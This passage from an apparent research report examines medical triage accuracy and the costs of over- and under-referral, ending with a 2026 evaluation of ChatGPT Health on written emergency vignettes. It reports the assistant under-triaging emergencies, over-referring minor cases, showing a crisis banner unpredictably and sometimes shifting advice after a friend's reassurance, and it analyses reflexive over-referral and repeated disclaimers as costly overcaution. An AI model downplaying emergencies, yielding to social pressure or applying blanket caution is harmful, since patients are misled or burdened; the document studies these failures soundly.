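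To narrow this range, we have to assume something about how well paramedics can tell the two groups apart. If their impressions of severity follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each group, a cut-off that exactly meets the targets does the least expected harm when a miss is about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 50 of the 1,000 people had serious injuries, the ratio would be about 68.

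The rule for building the paramedics' checklist implies a much lower ratio. For the 2011 guideline, an expert panel would add a criterion, such as a type of injury, if at least 20% of the people who met it were seriously injured. If the criterion catches people whom the rest of the checklist would miss, this rule allows up to four needless trips for each serious injury found, a ratio of 4.

In 2021 the panel changed its test. A criterion now qualifies if it is at least twice as common among seriously injured people as among others, or if it passes a similar test of discrimination. The panel wanted a measure that didn't depend on how common serious injuries were in each study. As a result, the implied harm of missing a serious injury, relative to that of a false alarm, now varies with how common serious injuries are. A criterion that only just passes implies that a miss is 4.5 times as harmful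 as a false alarm if 10% of injured people have serious injuries, and 9.5 times as harmful if 5% do.

These figures are rough, and the panel also considered ease of use and the quality of the evidence. Still, the checklist rule seems to require less caution than the 5% target, which may be one reason so few systems reach that target.

### How often trauma systems meet the standard

Newgard and colleagues cite a review in which trauma systems missed 14% to 34% of seriously injured patients and over-triaged 12% to 31% of the others. These systems stayed within the limit for over-triage but exceeded the stricter 5% limit for misses. *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* covers seven studies of trauma-team calls, with miss rates from 15.3% to 84.6%, all above the limit. Some studies report miss rates as low as 1%, but according to *Efficacy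 of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, no inclusive trauma system meets the 5% limit while keeping over-triage acceptable.

Ontario's error rates are almost the reverse of the standard. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) covers 281,268 injured adults between 2009 and 2020. Of those with severe injuries, 63.5% went first to a hospital that wasn't a trauma centre, while only 12.3% of those with minor injuries went to a trauma centre. Distance explains some of the misses, but more than 80% of Ontarians live within an hour of a lead trauma hospital.

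Staff at those trauma centres could easily have had the opposite impression, because 52.9% of the patients who came to them directly had minor injuries, while the patients whom paramedics had missed were in other hospitals. Similarly, a professional who receives referrals from an assistant would see every needless referral but none of the people whom the assistant had wrongly reassured.

Ontario introduced new triage guidelines in 2015, and the rate of under-triage immediately fell by 15.2%. It then rose by 2.4% a year. Tillmann and colleagues conclude that a system has to keep monitoring its error rates after it changes the rules.

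Many of the missed patients are old. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports that 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients in 2023 didn't get a trauma team, and 38 of them died. Of those 38, 36 were over 64, and 37 had been hurt in a low-energy fall, such as tripping at home. The registry can't show whether a trauma team would have saved them, but a rule based on dramatic accidents will tend to miss such patients. The 2021 American guideline added to its criteria low falls by people aged 65 or over with a significant blow to the head.

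Under-triage doesn't always harm patients. In an account published by the American Association for the Surgery of Trauma, one centre under-triaged 16% of its severely injured patients, but only 14% of those under-triaged died or needed emergency surgery or a procedure to stop bleeding. In *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation*, a small German study, under-triaged patients didn't spend longer in intensive care or die more often within 48 hours. The usual definition of under-triage relies on an injury severity score, which doesn't measure how much a different decision would have helped the patient.

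### How accurate triage nurses are

The largest study of ESI covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) defined the correct level by what each patient went on to need, and applied their definitions to the electronic records. Clinicians who checked 200 records by hand agreed with the result 96% of the time.

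Nurses under-triaged patients in 3.3% of all visits and over-triaged them in 28.9%. Among patients who turned out to need urgent interventions, such as help with breathing or critical drugs, nurses put only 65.9% in the two most urgent triage levels. They assigned level 4 to some stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs.

After adjusting for other factors, Sax and colleagues also found that nurses were 18.5% more likely to under-triage Black patients than white patients. Under-triage rates differed threefold between hospitals.

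A later study, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), measured how long under-triage delays care. Nurses had under-triaged 36.7% of the 5,929 patients studied, all of whom had one of three dangerous conditions. For patients with a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, under-triage delayed the order for a scan by about 9 minutes and the transfer or admission for treatment by about an hour. For patients with bleeding around the brain, it delayed the scan order by only 2.4 minutes, but delayed orders for drugs to lower blood pressure by 33 minutes.

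For the most serious type of heart attack, under-triage made almost no difference. Nurses in these hospitals follow a protocol for getting an electrocardiogram (ECG) quickly, and one was typically ordered within five minutes whatever the triage level. Giving a cheap test to everyone with a warning sign can make up for errors in judging individual patients. But this only works if the warning sign is present, and fewer than half of the patients with a torn aorta had reported chest pain as a main complaint.

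Nurses did worse with children in *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026), which also tested two language models. At a hospital in Istanbul, nurses triaged 1,505 children who had arrived without an ambulance. Paediatric specialists then assessed the same children without seeing the nurses' ratings, and their ratings matched the nurses' in 53.1% of cases.

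Many of the mismatches were minor, such as level 4 instead of level 5. More seriously, the nurses identified only 48 of the 129 children the specialists put at level 2. They almost never raised a false alarm at this level, since the specialists agreed with 48 of their 49 level 2 ratings. In effect, the nurses had set a very high threshold for declaring a child critical, which is the opposite of what the trauma standard recommends. They recognised 59.5% of the critical children who had a chronic illness and 28.3% of those who didn't, perhaps because a known illness made them look more carefully.

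The overall split between under-triage and over-triage is less certain. The study's summary figures are 34.5% and 12.4%, but the rates calculated from its table of individual ratings are 27.3% and 19.6%.

Triage tends to look more reliable in studies that use written cases. *Pediatric emergency triage systems* describes a study in which nurses and physicians gave the same answers 83% of the time on written scenarios about children. The two studies involved different staff, so the gap can't all be attributed to the format. But staff reading a written case don't have to pick out the facts that matter, which is much of the work with a crying toddler.

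### Triage by telephone and online

A telephone adviser's position is much closer to an assistant's, because neither can examine the patient. *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (Huibers, Smits and colleagues, 2011) reviewed studies of calls made when doctors' offices were closed. On average, triage was safe for 97% of real callers and for 89% of those with highly urgent problems. When researchers posed as patients with dangerous symptoms, triage was safe in only 46% of calls.

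England's NHS 111 line largely replaces the clinician on the first call with a fixed protocol. A call handler who isn't a clinician works through questions on a screen, starting with those that check for signs of a life-threatening problem. The software uses the answers to determine how soon the caller needs care and from whom, not to make a diagnosis.

*Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites* (Turner, O'Cathain and colleagues, 2013) compared four areas that tried the service with areas that hadn't. In the first year, visits to emergency departments did not change significantly, but ambulance call-outs rose by 2.9%. The protocol may not fully explain the rise, since the pilots also gave people a new, free number that was easy to remember.

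In *Potential for advice from doctors to reduce the number of patients referred to emergency departments by NHS 111 call handlers* (Anderson and Roland, 2015), general practitioners reviewed about 1,500 calls that the NHS 111 protocol had directed to an emergency department. They agreed with the referral in little more than a quarter of them, which suggests that the protocol refers far too many callers. However, the study only compared two sets of advice, so it can't show how many of the callers the doctors redirected would have been safer in hospital.

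Online symptom checkers also removed the call handler. Before language models, these were mostly programs that asked set questions and suggested a diagnosis, a level of urgency or both. *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) tested 23 of them on 45 written cases. Their urgency advice was right 57% of the time overall, 80% of the time for emergencies and 33% of the time for problems that people could treat at home. Four never recommended self-care.

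The symptom checkers thus erred toward over-referral, the more acceptable error under the trauma standard, but they still gave the wrong advice in a fifth of the emergency cases. Over-referral on easy cases doesn't guarantee that a system will catch the dangerous ones, since it may only mean that the system can't distinguish between them.

### Hindsight, missing patients and disagreement

Hindsight can make a sensible triage decision look wrong. In the Californian data, a common sign of under-triage was an injection of concentrated sugar for a patient at level 3. More than half of these patients took insulin or a similar drug, and some may have arrived with normal blood sugar that fell while they waited. Similarly, if a nurse assigns level 2 to a patient with a sudden, violent headache, and the only test the patient needs is a scan that comes back clear, the study counts the decision as over-triage.

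Error rates also depend on the outcome used to judge triage. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* judged ESI on 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness by whether they ended up in a critical care unit. By that measure, ESI over-triaged 65.5% of them, more than twice the Californian rate. But this measure can count patients as over-triaged even if they needed urgent tests for a suspected heart attack before safely going home.

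Published error rates can leave out some of the worst mistakes. To avoid counting minor injuries, Tillmann and colleagues excluded people whom an ordinary hospital had sent straight home, so someone sent home with an unnoticed serious injury would not count as a miss. Abril-Molina, Díaz-Rueda and Ocete-Hita (2026), in *Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center*, found that 23.4% of badly injured children in one intensive care unit had been under-triaged. They point out that this figure leaves out children who died on the way or whom other hospitals never transferred. The problem is probably worse for telephone and online triage, because someone who follows bad advice to stay at home may not appear in any hospital's data.

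Judging triage decisions against experts' opinions instead of outcomes avoids hindsight bias, but experts disagree. In *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026), four rheumatologists read 20 invented referral letters and chose, from five categories, the longest wait that wouldn't risk death or permanent damage. All four chose the same category for half of the letters and were within one category of each other for 90%. On average, pairs of rheumatologists chose the same category 68.3% of the time.

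Aygun and colleagues didn't measure how often their specialists agreed, so nobody knows how far above 53.1% the nurses could realistically have scored. If two specialists would have agreed on only 70% of the children, a nurse who agreed with one of them on 70% would have done as well as a second specialist.

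## What unnecessary referral costs

Triage standards allow many needless referrals for each missed emergency, on the assumption that a needless referral does little harm. Some of the harm is easy to measure in money, such as the bill for a hospital visit. Other harm falls on people who never asked the assistant anything, or appears only later, when someone ignores a correct warning.

### The bill for a needless trip

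The most detailed figures come from trauma care. *The Cost Of Overtriage* (Newgard, Staudenmayer and colleagues, 2013) studied 301,214 injured people whom ambulances took to 122 hospitals in the western United States. After adjustment for differences between patients, care cost $5,590 more per person at a top-level trauma centre than at an ordinary hospital. Even for minor injuries, the gap was $4,833.

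Under the paramedics' guidelines, 248,342 of these people were low-risk, but 34.3% of them went to a major trauma centre anyway. Sending that 34.3% to ordinary hospitals could have saved up to $136.7 million a year in 2008 dollars, or about $4,800 per patient, if those hospitals had room. However, the study's counts imply that at least 477 of the people rated low-risk and treated at a trauma centre over the three years were seriously injured. Following the guidelines strictly would have sent them elsewhere too.

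The cost of a needless referral is what it adds to the cost of whatever would have happened without it. *Costs of Transfer From Nontrauma to Trauma Centers* found that moving Canadian patients with minor injuries to a trauma centre raised their health costs over 30 days by 6.5%, or CAD$1.09 million a year in total. The increase was small partly because the study assumed these patients would otherwise have been admitted to another hospital.

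Without a referral to the emergency room, an assistant's user would often have stayed home, so the referral adds the full price of the visit. *Emergency Room Spending, Price, and Use Trends 2012-2021* (Hargraves, 2023) puts the average price of an emergency visit at $2,909 in 2021 for Americans with insurance through an employer. *Trends in treatment costs of U.S. emergency department visits* gives a national average of $1,082 in 2019. Both averages include heart attacks and broken hips, so they probably overstate the price of a visit that finds nothing wrong. The least complex visits are a better guide. According to MDedge, these cost $592 per visit in 2019 for people insured through large employers, of which the patient paid $205.

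Patients can't know in advance whether an emergency visit will be cheap. KFF's *Emergency Department Visits Exceed Affordability Threshold For Many Consumers With Private Insurance* reports that privately insured patients paid an average of $646 themselves. MDedge reports that a quarter of visits cost the patient more than $907. More than a third of American adults couldn't pay a $400 medical bill without borrowing.

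### Tests and treatment that follow

In Hargraves's figures, the basic evaluation cost $1,317 of the $2,909. The rest, more than half, paid for other things, including tests and treatment. A worried patient may have come for some of these, but tests also produce false positives. If 1,000 healthy people each have a test that is wrong 5% of the time, about 50 of them will get an alarming result and perhaps a second test that carries its own risks.

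Intensive care gives a rough idea of what happens when patients get more care than they need. *Association of Sociodemographic Factors With Overtriage, Undertriage, and Value of Care* compared surgical patients who went to intensive care unnecessarily with patients at similar risk who didn't. A hospital stay typically cost $16,200 for the over-triaged patients and $14,100 for the others. Slightly more of the over-triaged patients died (0.3%, compared with 0.0%), though this could easily be because their doctors had noticed something that the risk score left out. Under-triage looked worse, with 1.5% of under-triaged patients dying in hospital, compared with 0.7% of their comparison group. An assistant doesn't send anyone to intensive care, so its needless referrals should usually lead to much less treatment than this.

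### Crowding and other people's delays

A needless visit to an emergency department uses its space and staff. *The effect of low-complexity patients on emergency department waiting times* (2007) measured the effect on other patients using 4.1 million visits to 110 Ontario hospitals. Low-complexity patients were those who walked in, got a low urgency rating and went home. For every ten more of them who arrived in an eight-hour period, sicker patients stayed an average of 5.4 minutes longer and waited 2.1 minutes longer to see a doctor. The study calls this negligible. In a department of average size for the study, each low-complexity patient adds a total of about nine minutes to the stays of some 17 other patients.

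The effect could be larger for people an assistant sends in. Someone who arrives with chest pain won't get a low urgency rating, even if the cause turns out to be a pulled muscle. They will need an ECG and probably blood tests, and may be seen before other patients.

Long delays in emergency care are linked to more deaths. *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department* (2022), which covers England from 2016 to 2018, estimates one extra death for every 82 admitted patients who waited more than six to eight hours for a ward bed. The Office for National Statistics' *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025) found that, among patients who didn't need immediate care, the risk of death rose with time spent in the department. In that study, according to the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (2025), people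 who stayed more than 12 hours were twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who left within two. These are associations, and patients who wait longest may be sicker in ways that the records don't capture.

The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (2026) estimates that long waits were linked to 15,860 excess deaths in England in 2025. It counts one extra death for every 72 delayed patients, based on the 1,141,944 people who waited at least 12 hours and needed a ward bed.

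The College says departments are full because they can't move sick patients into wards, so it would be wrong to blame those deaths on needless referrals. It also complains about pressure to concentrate on the least sick. A person who goes home after an ECG doesn't take a ward bed. A needless referral adds to the main queue only if a cautious doctor admits the patient or the department is so short of staff that one more ECG delays somebody else's.

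### Warnings that people stop heeding

Hospital staff may ignore warnings when most of them are false. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms from bedside monitors were false, and nurses in intensive care faced 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Some nurses ignored alarms or turned them off, and American regulators have attributed deaths to this "alarm fatigue". *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 of the studies found mainly negative effects.

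Prescribing software has a similar problem. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) combined studies of warnings that two drugs may interact and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* examined 496 overrides by the doctors and other prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The others exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure. Severity labels don't solve the problem if they are usually wrong. At the hospital in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of "very severe" alerts. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

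Extra warnings can reduce the number of warnings people act on. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied reminders to 112 primary care clinicians, for example about overdue vaccinations. The chance that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, and so acts on 0.6 per visit on average. If a fourth reminder lowers the rate to 14%, the average falls to 0.56. The study compared clinicians instead of adding reminders experimentally, so this arithmetic may overstate the effect.

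Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians' responses to reminders depended on how many came at once and how many were repeats. The clinicians' overall workload made no difference, and the study found no sign that they gradually became numb to a new reminder.

### Approving without reading

The equivalent problem for agents is approval fatigue. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to approval fatigue.

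According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work, so they do seem to read requests about things they care about.

Anthropic also reports a more direct test, in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen at least 50 requests.

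About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even near the start of the session, so fatigue within the session can't be the whole explanation. They may have already been in the habit of approving requests, or failed to recognise the danger. People may also be more careful with their own projects than in a test environment, where losing a file would not have mattered to them. Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces most of these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

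These results favour designing agents to ask less often and about larger decisions. An agent that asks once before it sends a contract is more likely to get a considered answer than one that has already asked about forty file names.

### What the user loses

A referral helps only if the user can follow it. Almost half of American adults say they have delayed care because of cost, according to a KFF survey that MDedge describes. If an assistant tells one of them only to see a doctor about a rash, they may be no better off. A more useful reply would explain which changes would make the rash urgent and mention that a pharmacist can often look at it for free.

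Repeated disclaimers may also reduce users' trust in an assistant. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians' acceptance of reminders fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats about the same patient. The study covered clinicians at work, so the figure can't simply be applied to chatbot users, but repetition seems likely to affect them in a similar way. If answers about ibuprofen and sprained ankles both end with "please consult a healthcare professional", a user has little reason to notice the same sentence under an answer about chest pain.

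### Crisis lines and unwanted rescue

When someone mentions suicide, a needless referral can seem almost harmless, because giving a crisis line's number takes one sentence. There is also evidence that calling helps. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centres. The callers became significantly less suicidal during the call, and hopelessness and psychological pain kept falling over the following weeks among the 380 who took part in a follow-up. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have improved without help. They had also chosen to call, unlike a chatbot user who gets the number without asking for it.

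The harm of unnecessary referral comes mostly from people's fear of what will happen next. In *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2016), Gould, Lake and colleagues examined 491 calls from people counsellors judged to be in imminent danger. In about a quarter of them, the counsellor sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation. Such callers are a small minority of crisis line users, and sending help may have saved some of their lives. But in many places the responders include police, who can frighten and sometimes endanger someone in distress.

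Fear of losing control over what happens next can stop people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden such thoughts from their therapists. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences, above all being sent to hospital against their will, and nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced. The study can't show how common concealment is, because every participant had concealed suicidal thoughts. It does suggest that an automatic crisis response can discourage the people it is meant to help from speaking openly.

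An assistant should therefore need much stronger evidence of immediate danger to alert the authorities than to give someone a crisis line's number, since a mistaken alert can't be taken back and may discourage the person from mentioning suicide again. California's rule for companion chatbots, under which any expression of suicidal thoughts leads to a referral, is easy to defend if the chatbot keeps talking after it gives the number, but harder if the number replaces the conversation. The assistant can also explain what usually happens on a call, which may make the person less afraid to make one.

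### A million questions

When an assistant has many users, a small increase in its false-alarm rate can cause many more unnecessary referrals. Suppose people ask it a million questions about symptoms, and 1% of them, or 10,000, are having an emergency. The assistant can use a higher or lower threshold for sending people to an emergency department. With the higher threshold, it refers 80% of the emergencies (its sensitivity) and 10% of everyone else (its false-alarm rate). With the lower one, it refers 95% of the emergencies and 30% of everyone else. These rates are invented, and the example assumes at first that everyone follows the advice.

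| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 8,000 | 9,500 | 1,500 |
| Emergencies missed | 2,000 | 500 | −1,500 |
| Needless visits | 99,000 | 297,000 | 198,000 |
| Needless visits per emergency caught | 12.4 | 31.3 | 132 |

The lower threshold produces about 31 needless visits per emergency caught, but most of those emergencies would have been caught at the higher threshold too. The lower threshold catches 1,500 more and adds 198,000 needless visits, or 132 for each extra emergency caught. It is therefore better only if missing an emergency is more than 132 times as bad as a needless visit.

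At $592 a visit, the extra visits cost about $117 million, or $78,000 per extra emergency caught. If one in 50 of those emergencies would otherwise have been fatal, the cost per death prevented is about $3.9 million. American regulators have generally valued preventing a death at more than $10 million in recent years, so the lower threshold would be worth the money. If only one in 500 would have been fatal, the cost rises to $39 million and the higher threshold looks better, unless the other emergencies would have caused a lot of lasting disability. At the average price of $2,909 a visit, the cost per death prevented would be about $19 million even at the one-in-50 rate.

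The result also depends on how common emergencies are. If 5% of the questions came from people having an emergency, as might be true of questions about severe chest pain, catching each extra emergency would take about 25 needless visits. At 0.1%, it would take 1,332. An assistant that applies one cautious policy to every symptom will therefore cause far more needless visits for each extra emergency it catches than one that is especially cautious only about dangerous symptoms.

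### When over-referral is the safe error

People often defend over-referral by saying it is better to be safe than sorry. They are right in the case of one person with crushing chest pain and a hospital nearby, because that person could die, treatment works best when it is early, and an unnecessary visit would mean a wasted afternoon and a bill. They are also right in the case of someone who smells gas.

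The argument is weaker for a policy that covers everyone, because people respond to the policy. In the million-question example, only 3% of the people the assistant refers under the lower threshold are having an emergency, compared with 7% under the higher one. Users who notice this may become less likely to go. If the share who follow the advice falls by about 16%, for example from 80% to 67%, the lower threshold loses its advantage. With any larger fall, the more cautious assistant gets fewer people with emergencies to hospital. This result doesn't depend on assuming that money matters more than lives.

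It is uncertain whether users would react that strongly. The hospital evidence concerns staff who see dozens of alarms a day, while most people ask about worrying symptoms only occasionally. Someone who asks a chatbot about every ache is more like the hospital staff, and someone who spends all afternoon approving an agent's commands is even more like them.

Over-referral is also unsafe when the referral itself can hurt the person, as with an unwanted police visit or an unnecessary invasive test. And it doesn't help a user who can't get to the place the assistant recommends.

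An assistant can also miss fewer emergencies by getting better at telling them from minor problems, without lowering its threshold. *Optimal approach to improving trauma triage decisions* modelled both approaches for doctors choosing patients for trauma centres. Helping them to tell serious injuries from minor ones cost $62,799 for each additional year of life in full health, compared with current practice. Getting them to lower their threshold instead produced further gains, but at $104,975 for each additional year. Many American health economists would accept either price, so over-referral wasn't obviously wasteful even there. In the million-question example, an assistant that caught 95% of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of 15% instead of 30% would need 33 extra needless visits, not 132, for each extra emergency caught. Asking one more question about the pain before answering might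 achieve part of that improvement.

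## Tests of assistants on written emergency cases

Researchers often test whether an assistant refers the right people by giving it vignettes, short written cases with a reference answer. Semigran and colleagues tested symptom checkers this way in 2015. The cases involve no real patients, so a wrong answer does no harm, and researchers can change one detail to see whether the advice changes. But the result depends heavily on which cases they write and how they score the answers, and a 2026 dispute over one such test centered on both.

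### ChatGPT Health's first test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a ChatGPT feature for health questions from the public, on January 7, 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it two to four days later, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and blood tests.

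They ran each of these 60 vignettes 16 times, once for each combination of four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether someone else had offered an opinion about the symptoms, and whether a problem such as poor insurance made it hard to get care. This gave 960 responses.

ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors on the research team set the reference answers using clinical guidelines. They chose a single correct level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest. The main results come from the vignettes with a single correct level.

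| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency but badly on the most and least urgent ones. In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. In 83 of the 128 responses to people who could have stayed at home, it recommended more care than they needed, mostly a doctor's appointment, though it never sent them to an emergency department.

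It also chose the less urgent option, a 24–48 hour appointment, 72.7% of the time when the doctors would have accepted either of the top two levels. The doctors considered that choice safe, but an assistant that treated a missed emergency as much worse than a needless trip would probably favour the more urgent option.

Some of the over-triage looks like reasonable caution. In one scenario, a 24-year-old had a sore throat and a mild fever. When the message included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, all 16 responses correctly advised staying at home. Without the test result, 13 of 16 advised seeing a doctor, and these counted as errors because the reference answer was still to stay at home. According to the paper's supplement, another 31 of the 83 over-triaged responses concerned a young adult with rectal bleeding, whom many doctors might want to see.

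### Four vignettes about two conditions

The 51.6% figure comes from only four vignettes. Two describe a 36-year-old whose asthma attack has lasted 12 hours despite four uses of a rescue inhaler, and two describe a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and early diabetic ketoacidosis. The asthma vignettes account for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 15 of 16 runs when the message gave only symptoms, and in 13 of 16 when it included test results.

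One of those results was a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers the level, so a raised level can mean they are tiring and may soon stop breathing properly. ChatGPT Health correctly described this as an early warning sign but still recommended waiting for an appointment, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences".

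For ketoacidosis, adding test results made the advice worse. All 16 responses based on symptoms alone recommended going to the emergency department, but 5 of the 16 based on symptoms and blood results did not. Some of those five described the patient's normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring, although the other results showed a condition that needs emergency treatment.

In the published peer reviews, one reviewer questioned a headline claim based on so few emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues then added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. The researchers concluded that it recognises classic emergencies but can fail when the danger depends on how a condition is likely to develop.

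Combining both sets of emergencies would lower the miss rate from 51.6% to about 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies among its users, because the researchers didn't choose the cases to match what people ask about. The same reviewer pointed out that running a case 16 times isn't 16 separate tests if the details hardly affect the answer. In that sense, the study tested six emergencies, and ChatGPT Health had serious trouble with one and some trouble with another.

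The prompt also asked for a confidence score. Confidence averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and this small difference came mostly from some cases being harder than others. Among responses to the same case, confidence did not predict which were right. A rule that handed the least confident answers to a human would therefore have been little use for catching these mistakes.

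### When a friend says it's nothing

Half of the prompts included someone else's opinion, either false reassurance, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", or a false alarm. In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, 13.3% of responses shifted to a different level when the prompt included an opinion, compared with 3.3% when it didn't.

Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7, with a wide margin of error (3.7 to 36.6). Digital Health Insights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) overstates the result when it describes ChatGPT Health as easily persuaded by friends and family. An opinion changed the advice in roughly one response in ten. Of the 32 responses that shifted when there was an opinion, 30 stayed within the range the doctors had accepted. Another eight shifted without one, and 21 of the 40 shifts were towards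 less urgent care.

In urgent and emergency cases with a single correct level, opinions had no significant effect. Under-triage was less common with an opinion (13.4%) than without one (17.9%).

The patient's race and sex made no significant difference either, but the study was too small to rule out an effect. Its results are compatible with under-triage being anywhere from 8 percentage points less common to 14 points more common for Black patients than for white patients.

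### The crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can show a banner saying "Help is available", with a link to the American 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested when the banner appeared, using seven scenarios about people with suicidal thoughts. They again used two versions of each scenario and ran each of the 14 resulting vignettes 16 times, which produced 224 responses.

The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. According to the supplement, it appeared in all 16 runs of each of two vignettes, in 7 runs of a third and in 2 runs of the fourth. In total, it appeared in 41 of the 224 responses, or 18%.

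In one scenario, a 27-year-old had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared every time when the message gave only symptoms and history, but never when it also included normal blood results, which don't show whether someone is at risk of suicide.

The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the person had a method in mind and in 25 of 128 (20%) when they didn't. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe this pattern as inverted, with the banner more reliable for people at lower risk, but the counts support the simpler description that the banner was unpredictable.

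The study recorded whether the banner appeared but not whether the reply itself mentioned a crisis line, so some users who saw no banner might still have received a number. Even so, this failure is hard to defend, because showing a banner has so little downside. California's trigger for companion chatbots, any expression of suicidal thoughts, would have covered all 14 vignettes.

### OpenAI's reply

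An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection" of ChatGPT Health's "performance in real-world scenarios". The company's main argument, reported by Digital Health Insights, was that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI also said that only a limited number of users had access and that it was still working on safety before a wider release.

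The prompt did rule out that kind of conversation. It told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real conversations are unlikely to go better, because users leave out details that a well-written vignette includes. This is plausible, but their results don't clearly support it. Emergencies were under-triaged slightly more often when the message included test results (56.2%) than when it gave only symptoms (46.9%), although the difference could easily be due to chance. A follow-up question can also recover what a user left out. Trials with real users are a better way to find out which effect is larger.

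### The same cases in other formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They didn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. They used one variant of each vignette, in which the patient had no outside opinion and no difficulty getting care, and ran each one twice in most formats.

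Each format used either the original prompt, laid out like a form, or a rewrite of the same facts in a patient's own style. The model either had to choose one of the four levels by letter or could answer freely. Two language models then assigned each free answer to a level, based on its main recommendation.

| Message | Answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
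| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The format made little difference to overall accuracy, but the miss rate for the four emergency vignettes ranged from 16.7% to 50.0%.

The figure makes the free-text misses look worse than they were. The scorers put the advice in every miss at the 24–48 hour level, though much of it was to be seen the same day. A typical answer to the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The four-level scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so scorers have to assign advice to be seen today to one of those two levels.

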